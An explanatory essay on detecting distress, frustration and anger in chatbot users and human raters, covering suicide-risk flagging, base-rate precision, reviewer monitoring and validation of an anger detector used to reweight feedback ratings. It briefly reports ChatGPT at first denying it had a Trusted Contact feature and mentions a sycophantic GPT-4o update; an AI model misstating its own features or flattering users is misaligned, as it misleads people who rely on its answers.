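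Reliability models assume that each item has a right answer, which isn't true of every preference, so a rater with unusual tastes may look like a poor one. They also can't detect a change that affects all raters at once, so they would not have detected the effect of the festival at Bing.

#### Schedules and breaks

Changing how labelling is scheduled can prevent some of the effects of mood on ratings. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), crowd workers said that their mood on the day could affect their labels, and one described having to leave the computer about every 30 minutes when labelling hate speech. Thomas and colleagues recommend limiting how much a judge labels in one session or day. They also advise companies that are comparing systems to have judges rate them all at the same time, so that a bad day affects them equally, and to repeat some items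 in a later batch. The repeated items would reveal changes shared by all the judges, which reliability models don't detect.

#### Asking the rater

A company can also ask people about their ratings. A "can't judge" button lets a tired or upset rater avoid guessing, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers change dramatically when researchers add an "I don't know" option. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* suggests asking voters to explain their votes, which discourages careless ones. A written explanation can also show why a rater is angry. If the programmer writes that the fix still crashes on an empty file, an engineer can run the code to check the complaint.

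## Flagging distress and monitoring human reviewers

Some detectors alert someone, switch the conversation to a different model, or add to a count, without changing people's ratings. The most developed use is finding chatbot users who may be suicidal. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is over 1.2 million people, according to *Beyond the Flag* (2026).

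Suicidal intent can be easier to detect than anger because people sometimes write that they plan to end their life, and software doesn't have to infer it from their tone. But people also hint, joke, write fiction and ask on behalf of friends, so the same words can mean different things.

### What follows a flag

In August 2025, ChatGPT mostly responded to suicidal users with sympathy and a helpline number. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that human reviewers read conversations in which someone seemed to be planning to harm others, and could refer those cases to the police. The company did not refer self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy.

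OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would also send some conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, which takes longer to work through the context and, in the company's tests, follows safety guidelines more consistently. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system switches models message by message and that ChatGPT tells users which model is active when asked. Turley was replying to strong reactions from GPT-4o users, so even a response as mild as switching models can annoy people.

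OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes alerts for parents who link their account to their teenager's. Software looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what it finds. If the reviewers see acute distress, the company contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar scheme for adults, who have been able to nominate a friend or relative since May 2026. When the software flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start talking to them. Reviewers then aim to decide within an hour whether to send a notice. The notice mentions self-harm in general terms and includes no part of the chat.

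Other developers have made similar choices. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes alerts for parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account. People review every flagged chat first, and they alert the parent if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Anthropic says that a classifier on Claude.ai triggers a banner with links to helplines. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reports that Gemini also directs users to a hotline when a chat suggests a possible crisis.

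A notice can go out only if the user has named a contact. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that ChatGPT did not mention its Trusted Contact feature to a new user and at first denied having it. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. If a detector catches 90 percent of people at risk, reviewers confirm 90 percent of those, and one user in ten has named a contact, a notice goes out for about 8 percent of the people at risk.

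The people who sign up may also differ from those who most need help. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs support groups, told NPR that group members who had experienced suicidal thoughts wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, was less sure about people who have never told anyone about such thoughts, because they often believe they are a burden to others.

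### Published evidence on accuracy

Developers have mostly published figures on how well their chatbots respond to people in distress. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77 percent. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of single messages showing clear risk and in 86 percent of longer test conversations. These figures don't measure how many at-risk people a classifier misses or how many of its flags are wrong.

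The same is true of OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). It describes short notes, called safety summaries, that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50 percent.

The fullest public figures on detecting distress come from Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. In *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language model used to audit Ash's conversations had flagged all six and five others. Its recall was 100 percent, its false-positive rate 0.8 percent and its precision 55 percent. But with only six real cases, the true recall could be as low as 54 percent.

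Ash monitors live conversations with a different classifier, which missed more cases. Among 20,000 conversations, the audit model flagged 800, of which the live classifier had detected 456. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and found 80 real cases. If all 456 detections were right, the live classifier found 85 percent of the real cases among the 800, and if any were wrong, it found a smaller share. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, and the classifier didn't flag later messages written only in that code.

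The chatbot itself gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 cases, so it made up for most of the classifier's misses. Four of the six people who wrote the study work for Ash's developer. The clinicians judged transcripts, and nobody asked the users how they had felt, so the study measures agreement with expert readers.

ChatGPT's alerts to parents have performed poorly in outside tests. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that testers had explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering an alert to the parent. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, which had called the parental controls a good starting point a year earlier. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI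 disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

Two alerts in 450 prompts don't establish a recall figure, because some prompts may not have called for an alert, and a missing alert could be the fault of the detector, the reviewers or the account link. Whichever of them failed, a parent relying on the alerts would not be warned.

Regulation may produce some better evidence. California requires operators of companion chatbots to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, and to report to the state every year from July 2027. *Beyond the Flag* argues that the general moderation tools many developers use are unsuited to measuring suicidal ideation because they return a coarse self-harm score or category. Such a score can fail to distinguish someone who has passing thoughts of death from someone with a plan and the means to carry it out.

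### Why most flags are wrong

Suicidal intent is rare, which lowers a detector's precision. If $p$ is the share of people at risk, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

The table shows the results for a million users if $p$ is OpenAI's 0.15 percent and the detector has 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate. We also assume that human reviewers confirm 90 percent of the real cases they see and mistakenly confirm 5 percent of the false alarms.

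| | At risk | Not at risk | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | |
| Flagged by the detector | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Confirmed by a reviewer | 1,215 | 499 | 71% |

About 99 percent of this detector's flags would be right in a test with equal numbers of people at risk and not at risk, but only 12 percent are right among ordinary users. For half of them to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.14 percent. Ash's audit model had a larger share of correct flags because real cases made up 1 percent of its conversations. With the same error rates and a prevalence of 0.15 percent, about 15 percent of its flags would be right.

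Human review removes most of the false alarms, but it takes a lot of work. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. At the rates in the example, the detector would flag about 10 million of them a week. If each review took five minutes, OpenAI would need more than 20,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its team as small, so it presumably reviews far fewer people, either by reviewing only users with a parent or contact to notify or by setting a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold would miss more of the people at risk.

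### When 12 percent is good enough

Suppose that acting on a correct flag does an amount of good $B$, and acting on a wrong one does an amount of harm $H$. If a share $q$ of the flags is right, acting on all of them does more good than harm when

$$\frac{B}{H} > \frac{1-q}{q}$$

At 12 percent precision, flagging does more good than harm only if the benefit to one person at risk is more than about seven times the harm to one person flagged by mistake. An offer of help, such as a helpline banner, easily meets this condition because it takes only a moment of a calm user's attention and may save someone else's life. Anthropic's protocol also calls for the banner when a user is writing fiction about suicide or asking how to help a friend, so some apparent false alarms are deliberate.

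A notice to a parent is much harder to justify at that precision. In the example, it would alarm nearly 10,000 families by mistake for every million users. Some teenagers would lose the privacy of a conversation they had good reason to keep from their parents, and parents who received several false alarms might ignore a real one. Human review reduces the mistaken notices to about 500, and a correct notice then has to do only about 0.4 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm.

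OpenAI and Meta both argue that when it is unclear whether a teenager is in danger, a false alarm to parents is better than silence. That is reasonable if the alerts don't change what teenagers write. But a teenager who expects a chatbot to tell their parents may stop confiding in it, and the detector can't flag distress that the teenager doesn't write about. Tests on existing conversations can't measure this effect.

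Contacting emergency services requires even stronger evidence, because a police visit can frighten or endanger the person it is meant to protect. Meta is building an option for its chatbot to trigger this contact. The company made more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services in a year based on Facebook and Instagram posts, but did not report how many of the people were in danger.

A company can show the banner at a low score, send the chat to a reviewer at a higher one, and let only a person decide whether to contact anyone. The programmer who typed "this is useless" might then, at worst, see an unnecessary link.

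### Counting frustration

Other companies only want to know whether users are getting more frustrated. The word list in Claude Code, which the March 2026 leak revealed, serves this purpose. Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* quotes Boris Cherny, Claude Code's creator, confirming that the signal goes to a dashboard and helps the company judge whether people are having a good experience.

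A detector with known faults can still reveal a trend. If $p$ is now the true share of frustrated messages, the share that the detector reports is

$$m = f + (r - f)\,p$$

As long as $r$ and $f$ stay the same, $m$ rises and falls with $p$, but by a smaller amount. The swear-word detector that Hernandez Caralt and colleagues tested on phone calls found 1 percent of the frustrated conversations and raised no false alarms. Suppose Claude Code's list performs the same on messages. If 10 percent of a million messages are frustrated, it flags 1,000. If 12 percent are, it flags 1,200. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, so the dashboard would show the change even though the list misses 99 percent of the frustrated messages.

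But the list would also flag 1,200 messages if frustration stayed at 10 percent and users swore a little more, raising recall from 1 to 1.2 percent. That could happen if a release attracted younger or less formal users, or if people who had read about the leak began swearing so that the dashboard would register it. Measured frustration could also fall because the angriest users had left.

False trends arise even more easily when the state is rare. With 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate, a detector flags 1.13 percent of users as at risk when the true figure is 0.15 percent. If the true figure doubled, the flagged share would rise to 1.27 percent. It would rise by the same amount if the true figure stayed the same and the false-positive rate went from 1 to 1.13 percent. An update to the detector, or a popular television drama about suicide, could easily cause that change.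 OpenAI warns that its later estimates may not be comparable with earlier ones because its definitions and tools change. To tell a real increase from a change in the error rate, a company has to check a fresh sample of messages in each period.

### OpenAI's classifiers of emotional cues

Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab counted a wider range of signs in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). They wrote 25 prompts for a language model to check whether a conversation shows a particular cue. Five cover broad themes, such as loneliness and dependence on the chatbot. The other 20 cover details, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name, and run only if a related broad prompt has detected its theme. They applied the prompts to over 3 million conversations without anyone reading the chats.

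Most heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode rarely or never triggered a given classifier, but a small number triggered some classifiers in more than half of their conversations. Counts can support this kind of finding, and Phang and colleagues present their results as descriptive statistics that may be wrong about individual conversations.

One source of error affects long conversations in particular. In the basic design, a conversation counts as showing a cue if any single message does. If each message has a false-positive rate $a$, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ messages is

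$$1 - (1-a)^n$$

With $a$ at 1 percent, this probability is about 5 percent for 5 messages and 39 percent for 50. Anyone comparing light and heavy users would therefore find more "loneliness" among those with longer chats, even if both groups felt the same. Phang and colleagues ran a separate analysis to adjust for this. For the 3 million conversations, they also had the model judge each conversation as a whole, which avoids accumulating errors across messages but may not remove the effect of length.

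A change in how people use a product could similarly distort the count. Most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as typed ones. Phang and colleagues attribute this to differences in use, which is plausible, since people may speak more personally than they type. If voice became more popular, the overall rate of emotional cues would rise even if no user became more emotional.

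The team had some independent evidence that the classifiers detect real differences between users. Among about 400 users who also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. In a trial with 981 participants, people who had reported more loneliness at the start later showed more emotional cues in their chats. Both results compare groups, so they support using the classifiers for counting but are little help in judging whether one flagged user is lonely.

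These totals are also built from individual records. The team stored no chat text, but it linked each label to an internal identifier so that it could follow users over time. As with Claude Code's log, a company could later use such records for other purposes.

### Monitoring the people who check AI

Anthropic reportedly uses a fuller mood detector on its own staff. According to a developer quoted by Tangermann, when an employee using Claude Code seems frustrated, they see a message inviting them to share the transcript, much like a prompt to file a bug report. The employee can refuse, so a false alarm does little harm. The same label would be more troubling if a manager used it to judge the employee's performance.

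Companies have good reason to worry about the people who oversee AI, because almost every serious step after a distress flag depends on a reviewer who is paying attention, and attention fades over time. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers searching images for tools missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Reading chats is a different task, but a reviewer who has just dismissed 30 false alarms may well be too quick to dismiss the next chat. If so, a detector with low precision wastes reviewers' time and also makes them worse at catching real cases.

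Detecting inattention differs from reading emotion because a company can check the result against the reviewer's mistakes. Airport security services insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage and record whether the screener notices. A company could likewise mix old chats with known outcomes into the queue. If a reviewer misjudges more of them in the fourth hour than in the first, the company can see the decline without inferring any inner state. Anger has no comparable test because the only direct evidence of it is what the person reports.

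Physical signs of fatigue are useful too, though the best evidence comes from driving, where closing eyelids coincide with lapses of attention. A reviewer can also be awake and looking at the screen without paying attention. Records of working hours are cheaper and less intrusive than a camera, and at Bing they were enough to show that judges became more lenient as a session went on.

Stress is closer to emotion and has many of the same problems, since a wristband can't distinguish the effects of a disturbing chat from those of strong coffee. A company also doesn't need a sensor to know that reading about suicide all day is distressing. It can limit reviewers' hours on such material and offer support to all of them. The law in Europe and California largely forbids employers from inferring workers' emotions.

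Monitoring can also change the behaviour it measures. A 2022 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves workers' performance, but found that it increases their stress. A stress detector may therefore cause some of the stress it detects. Reviewers who fear losing shifts will try to look calm, so the detector is likely to miss the people it is supposed to protect. Reviewers can also game measures of speed by leaving a chat open for two minutes without reading it. Planted chats are harder to game, but only while reviewers can't tell them from real ones.

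Reviewers may also become less willing to raise vague doubts if the company scores how quickly they work or how often they agree with colleagues. Before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, the most useful warning came from testers who couldn't say exactly what was wrong. A monitoring system that treated their hesitation as poor performance would have discouraged them from reporting their doubts.

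## Validating a detector before it is used

Suppose a company employs raters who mark a chatbot's answers as good or bad and add a short comment. They work in English and Spanish, in countries where the law allows emotion inference at work. The company has a detector that flags raters as angry based on their comments, and the company wants to halve the weight of the flagged raters' ratings in training.

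*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that developers should state and test the assumptions behind a measurement before using it. The paper adapts social scientists' tests of reliability and validity for software that scores people, such as teachers and criminal defendants. Most of these tests also suit an anger detector.

### A claim that could turn out false

The company first writes down that it believes flagged raters are angry and judge answers less accurately than other raters, by enough to justify giving their ratings half the weight.

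The last part can be a number, the weight a flagged rating should get relative to an unflagged one. When several raters judge the same answer, the best weight for each vote is proportional to the logarithm of its odds of being right. Suppose unflagged ratings are right 80 percent of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. A flagged rating should then get half the weight if it is right 67 percent of the time, or odds of 2 to 1, because the logarithm of 2 is half the logarithm of 4. If flagged ratings are right 78 percent of the time, they should get about 0.9 of the weight. The rule only approximates what happens when a reward model learns from single ratings, but it gives the company a testable prediction.

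### Asking raters how they feel

After a small random sample of ratings, the company asks the rater how irritated they feel right now, from 0 to 8, and whether the cause is the answer, the task or something else. The company decides in advance which scores count as angry. It also promises that the replies will not affect anyone's pay or how much their ratings count.

If the prompt appeared only after a flag, the company could calculate precision but would never learn about the angry raters the detector had missed. Radiologists once had a similar problem. Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli (2024) recount in *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* that early studies of breast MRI included only a few cases that had gone on to biopsy, and the technique got a reputation for false alarms that lasted about two decades.

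Monti and colleagues also prefer "reference standard" to "gold standard" because no standard is perfect, and their term suits self-reports well. Some raters will choose a middle score, neither calm nor angry, and the company should publish how many did so instead of quietly leaving them out.

### Errors in each group and language

Monti and colleagues give a formula for the number of people needed to estimate a rate:

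$$n = \frac{Z^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

Here $p$ is the expected rate, $E$ is the acceptable margin of error, and $Z$ is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. To estimate a false-positive rate of about 10 percent to within 3 percentage points, the company needs 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03², or about 384 people.

All 384 must be people who were not angry, because the false-positive rate concerns only them. If a tenth of raters are angry, the company has to survey about 427 people in each group. Each report should come from a different person, since ten reports from one habitually blunt rater are little evidence about anyone else. Even then, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 4 points, so a smaller gap could be due to chance.

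Recall is harder to measure because angry raters are scarce. Estimating a recall of 80 percent to within 3 points requires 683 angry raters, and the company has to ask roughly 6,800 people to find them. For a margin of 10 points, it needs about 62 angry raters, which means asking about 615 people.

An overall error rate can hide large differences between dialects. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on 875 Los Angeles tweets, about half of them with many features of African American Vernacular English. Only African American annotators fluent in the dialect set the reference labels for the dialect tweets. SpanEmo, a popular text detector, had a false-positive rate for anger of 25 percent on General American English and 60 percent on the dialect. GPT-4o-mini made fewer mistakes, but its false-positive rate was 2.8 times as high on the dialect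 as on General American English. The ratio was only slightly lower, at 2.6, for a version of GPT-4o-mini trained further on community-driven texts.

The reference labels came from three readers rather than the people who wrote the tweets, so the study measures perceived anger. Dorn and colleagues also counted an emotion as present whenever SpanEmo scored it at 0.05 or higher. This low threshold probably inflated both of SpanEmo's rates, but it can't explain the gap for GPT-4o-mini, which chose labels directly.

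If a tenth of the raters in each group were angry and SpanEmo detected 80 percent of them at that threshold, it would flag about 31 percent of the ratings from the first group and 62 percent from the second. If the company then halved the weight of flagged ratings, an average rating would count for 0.85 in the first group and 0.69 in the second. Dialect speakers would have about a fifth less influence per rating, although they were no angrier.

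The company should also run the detector twice on the same comments, rewording the instructions the second time if it is a language model. Because the comments are the same, any difference in their scores comes from the detector. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although teachers rarely change that much in a year.

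### Confidence and abstention

A detector may give a probability of anger instead of a yes or no. It is well calibrated if about 70 percent of the comments to which it gives a probability of 70 percent come from angry raters. To measure this, the company sorts comments into bins by the detector's confidence and calculates the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|a_b - c_b|$$

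where $n_b$ is the number of comments in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, $a_b$ is the share the detector got right, and $c_b$ is its average confidence.

*Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (2026) tested open language models on short written scenes. Their average confidence, calculated from the probabilities of their answers, was between 92 and 99.8 percent, but they were right only 71 to 84 percent of the time. The models' stated confidence had different errors. Llama-3.1-8B's averaged 0.47 out of 1, although the model was right 84 percent of the time. The company should therefore correct the detector's probabilities against its own raters' self-reports before using those probabilities. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) recommends that emotion systems report calibrated probabilities and document what their labels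 represent and how people disagreed about them.

A detector should also be able to abstain. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, point out that a single confidence score mixes up two reasons for doubt. People may disagree about an expression, or the input may be unlike anything in the training data. They trained five models on the same photographs of faces and measured how unfamiliar a new image was by

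$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} H(p_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the set of probabilities from model $k$, $\bar p$ is the average of these sets across all five models, and $H$ is entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are evenly spread. If every model gives anger and neutral 50 percent each, the result is zero, and the face is merely ambiguous. If three models give anger 100 percent and the other two give neutral 100 percent, the result is 0.67, which suggests an unfamiliar image.

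The system sent unfamiliar images to a person and reported ambiguous ones as ambiguous. It kept about 1.8 times as many ambiguous faces as a single score did when both rejected the same share of unfamiliar images. But it separated unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones poorly. Even for the most heavily corrupted images, the area under the ROC curve was only 0.70, where chance is 0.50, and the measure of unfamiliarity also rose when human annotators disagreed.

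Conformal prediction is another way to build in abstention. The company chooses an error rate, say 10 percent, and measures how well the correct label fits the detector's output on comments with known labels. It then sets a cut-off that about 90 percent of those correct labels pass. For each new comment, the detector outputs every label that passes, and this set contains the correct label at least 90 percent of the time. *Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets* (2025) applies the method to voices. *EmoRouter* (2026) describes a system that uses further signals, such as another recording channel, whenever the set contains more than one emotion.

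The 90 percent figure is an average over all comments. If 5 percent of comments receive the single label "angry", every one of those labels could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee also requires the new comments to come from the same population as the labelled ones, so it no longer holds when the company starts hiring in another country.

Whichever method the company uses, it has to decide how an abstention affects a rating's weight. The sensible choice is to leave the weight at 1, because a detector's failure to classify a comment is not evidence against the person who wrote it.

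### Do flagged raters judge worse?

To test whether flagged raters judge worse, experts take a sample of flagged and unflagged ratings and rate the answers themselves, without seeing the flag, the original rating or the comment. Bad answers anger people and may also be easier or harder to judge, so the flagged and unflagged ratings should be of the same answers.

If unflagged ratings are right 80 percent of the time and flagged ones 67 percent, the company needs to check about 180 ratings of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a fall to 77 percent as reliably would take almost 3,000 of each, but a fall that small would not justify halving the weight given to anyone's ratings.

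The company can also show raters some items twice, but calm people are inconsistent too, so it needs a baseline. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer "much" better (74 percent) than "slightly" better (59 percent). A flagged rater who reverses a third of close decisions may therefore be behaving normally. For scores out of 100, the company could use Ghafouri and colleagues' cut-off, a difference of at least 15 points between near-identical items.

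The company should compare each rater's flagged ratings with their own unflagged ones, as well as with other raters' ratings. Otherwise, a few careless raters who always write bluntly could make anger look harmful.

Anyone validating the detector should also check whether self-reported anger predicts mistakes. If only the detector's anger flag predicts them, the detector is probably picking up something other than anger. Jacobs and Wallach call this a failure of discriminant validity. They cite software that American health-care providers used to find the patients who needed the most care. The software predicted costs instead of needs. Because Black patients had less access to care, their past costs were lower, and only 18 percent of the patients it selected were Black.

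### What the detector adds

The company already has the rating, the comment, the time the rater spent, the hour of the shift and the rater's record on repeated items. It can fit one model that predicts experts' disagreement from these alone and a second that also uses the detector's flag, then compare them on raters whose data was not used to fit either model. If the second model does not predict better, the company has no use for the detector, even if it is accurate.

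The detector reads the same comment that the first model uses, so it can summarise the comment but can't add information to it. A language model that judges whether the comment's complaint is reasonable, as the Qwen Team's did, might predict mistakes better than one that judges the writer's mood.

*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of how people want robots to behave, offers a simpler alternative. Participants answered 20 of its 1,800 scenarios again, and the combined result gave more weight to those who repeated their choices more often. This method needs no theory of emotion, but it can penalise people who changed their minds for good reasons, so it should get the same expert check.

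### Training with and without the flagged ratings

Even if a flag predicts mistakes, removing the flagged ratings may not improve the reward model. To test this, the company trains one model on all the ratings, another without the flagged ones, and several more with the same number of ratings removed at random. It then compares how often each model agrees with new expert judgements. These judgements must cover answers that made raters angry, or the test will miss the harm that filtering is most likely to do.

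The random drop shows the effect of training on less data, which sometimes helps. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) trained chatbots on the full Skywork collection of preferences and on a random tenth of it. Training on the random tenth gave a score of 19.6 on a standard test, against 18.1 for the full set. Anyone who had used an emotion filter to choose the tenth, and compared the result only with the full set, could have credited the filter with an improvement that random selection also produces. When Qi and colleagues trained reward models instead, the random tenth did worse than the full set in all four collections, so the effect of shrinking the data is hard to predict.

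*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared 15,607 well-structured examples of reasoning, selected from 62,562, with a random selection. The team predicted in advance that the well-structured examples would win by more than 2 points, but they scored 69.5, against 69.0 for the random selection and 69.5 for the full set. The paper calls the random selection "a control we should have run first".

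A single random draw of training examples can do well by luck, so the company should report the average and spread of several. *Worse than Random* (2026) gives the same warning about a different selection problem. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) used five random draws and found that no method of choosing training examples consistently beat them by more than 1 percent. Suppose the company's five random models agree with the experts on 71.4, 71.9, 72.1, 72.5 and 72.8 percent of answers, and the emotion-filtered model agrees on 72.6 percent. The filtered model beats the random models' average, but one random model did better, so the company has no good evidence that the filter helps.

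Some ways of cleaning preference data do seem to work. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 methods on four datasets. The best method removed preferences that most of six reward models disagreed with, and it raised the average score on all four datasets. But the score on one dataset fell from 6.5 to 5.7 when a single language model selected the preferences to remove. Yeh and Li mainly compared the methods with no cleaning, rather than with removing preferences at random, and they acknowledge that they could not measure how many good preferences each method discarded.

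They also looked at 50 preferences that the best method had marked for removal from one collection. Many involved poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, so the method may have helped by removing bad questions rather than bad judgements. An emotion filter could do the same, and comparing it with a control that drops ratings at random would not reveal this. The company therefore needs a second control, which drops random ratings with the same mix of topics, languages and verdicts as the flagged ones. If the filter beats the first control but not the second, anger isn't the reason for the improvement.

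The company plans to halve the weights of flagged ratings rather than drop them, so it has to repeat the comparison with half weights, for flagged ratings and for randomly chosen ones. It can't assume that the two policies have the same effect, because the Qwen Team found that a small reduction in weight helped its model but complete removal hurt it.

The company might want to save money by replacing the experts with a language model. Before trusting the model's judgments, it would have to apply Jacobs and Wallach's tests to them, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) does for language models used as judges.

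### Stopping, notice and retesting

Before seeing any results, the company names someone with the power to stop the project and lists what would oblige them to do it:

- Experts find that flagged ratings are right more than 75 percent of the time.
- The false-positive rates of two groups differ by more than 5 points.
- The flag doesn't improve predictions of experts' disagreement.
- The model trained with reduced weights fails to beat every random control.
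- After launch, complaints fall and the experts see no improvement in the answers.

The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, but choosing them early prevents the company from moving them after a disappointing result.

Raters should know what the software infers, from which text, and what happens to their ratings. They should also be able to see when a rating is flagged and reject the flag, which restores the rating's full weight. Jacobs and Wallach describe school districts that used the teacher scores to decide who kept their jobs, often giving teachers no way to contest them, and schools that responded by manipulating the scores.

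Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that candidates for a position present themselves as more analytical when they know that AI is assessing them, because they believe it values that trait. Raters who know about an anger detector may likewise write more calmly. The company should therefore tell raters about the detector before collecting the validation data, so that it tests the detector on the kind of comments the detector will receive in use.

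A new round of self-reports and expert checks is needed whenever the detector or its prompt changes, or when the detector is used with a new language or group of raters. A major update to the chatbot also requires one, because raters will then be reacting to different answers.

### How failures appear in the data

Suppose the company launched the detector without running the group tests. English and Spanish speakers each supply half the ratings, a fifth of the answers are bad, and raters mark every answer correctly. Raters get angry at 30 percent of the bad answers and 5 percent of the good ones. The detector's recall is 80 percent, and its false-positive rate is 10 percent in English and 30 percent in Spanish. By the sixth month, raters have learned to write calmly, which halves the recall and both false-positive rates.

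| | Before launch | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that experts judge bad | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Complaints, each counted once | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Complaints after weighting | 20% | 18.6% | 19.4% |
| Spanish speakers' share of the total weight | 50% | 47.4% | 48.8% |
| Ratings flagged as angry | None | 26% | 13% |
| Raters who report being angry | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the first month, weighted complaints fall even though the answers are no better. The company can see this only if it keeps the unweighted figure and keeps paying experts to check a random sample. Spanish speakers also lose influence, even though the weighted complaint rate is almost the same in both languages (18.5 and 18.8 percent).

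By the sixth month, the raters' self-reports show that they are as angry as before, and the chatbot hasn't changed, but people write differently. As a result, the number of flags has halved, which a manager might mistake for a sign that raters are happier. Weighted complaints have risen slightly, which could look like a decline in the chatbot.
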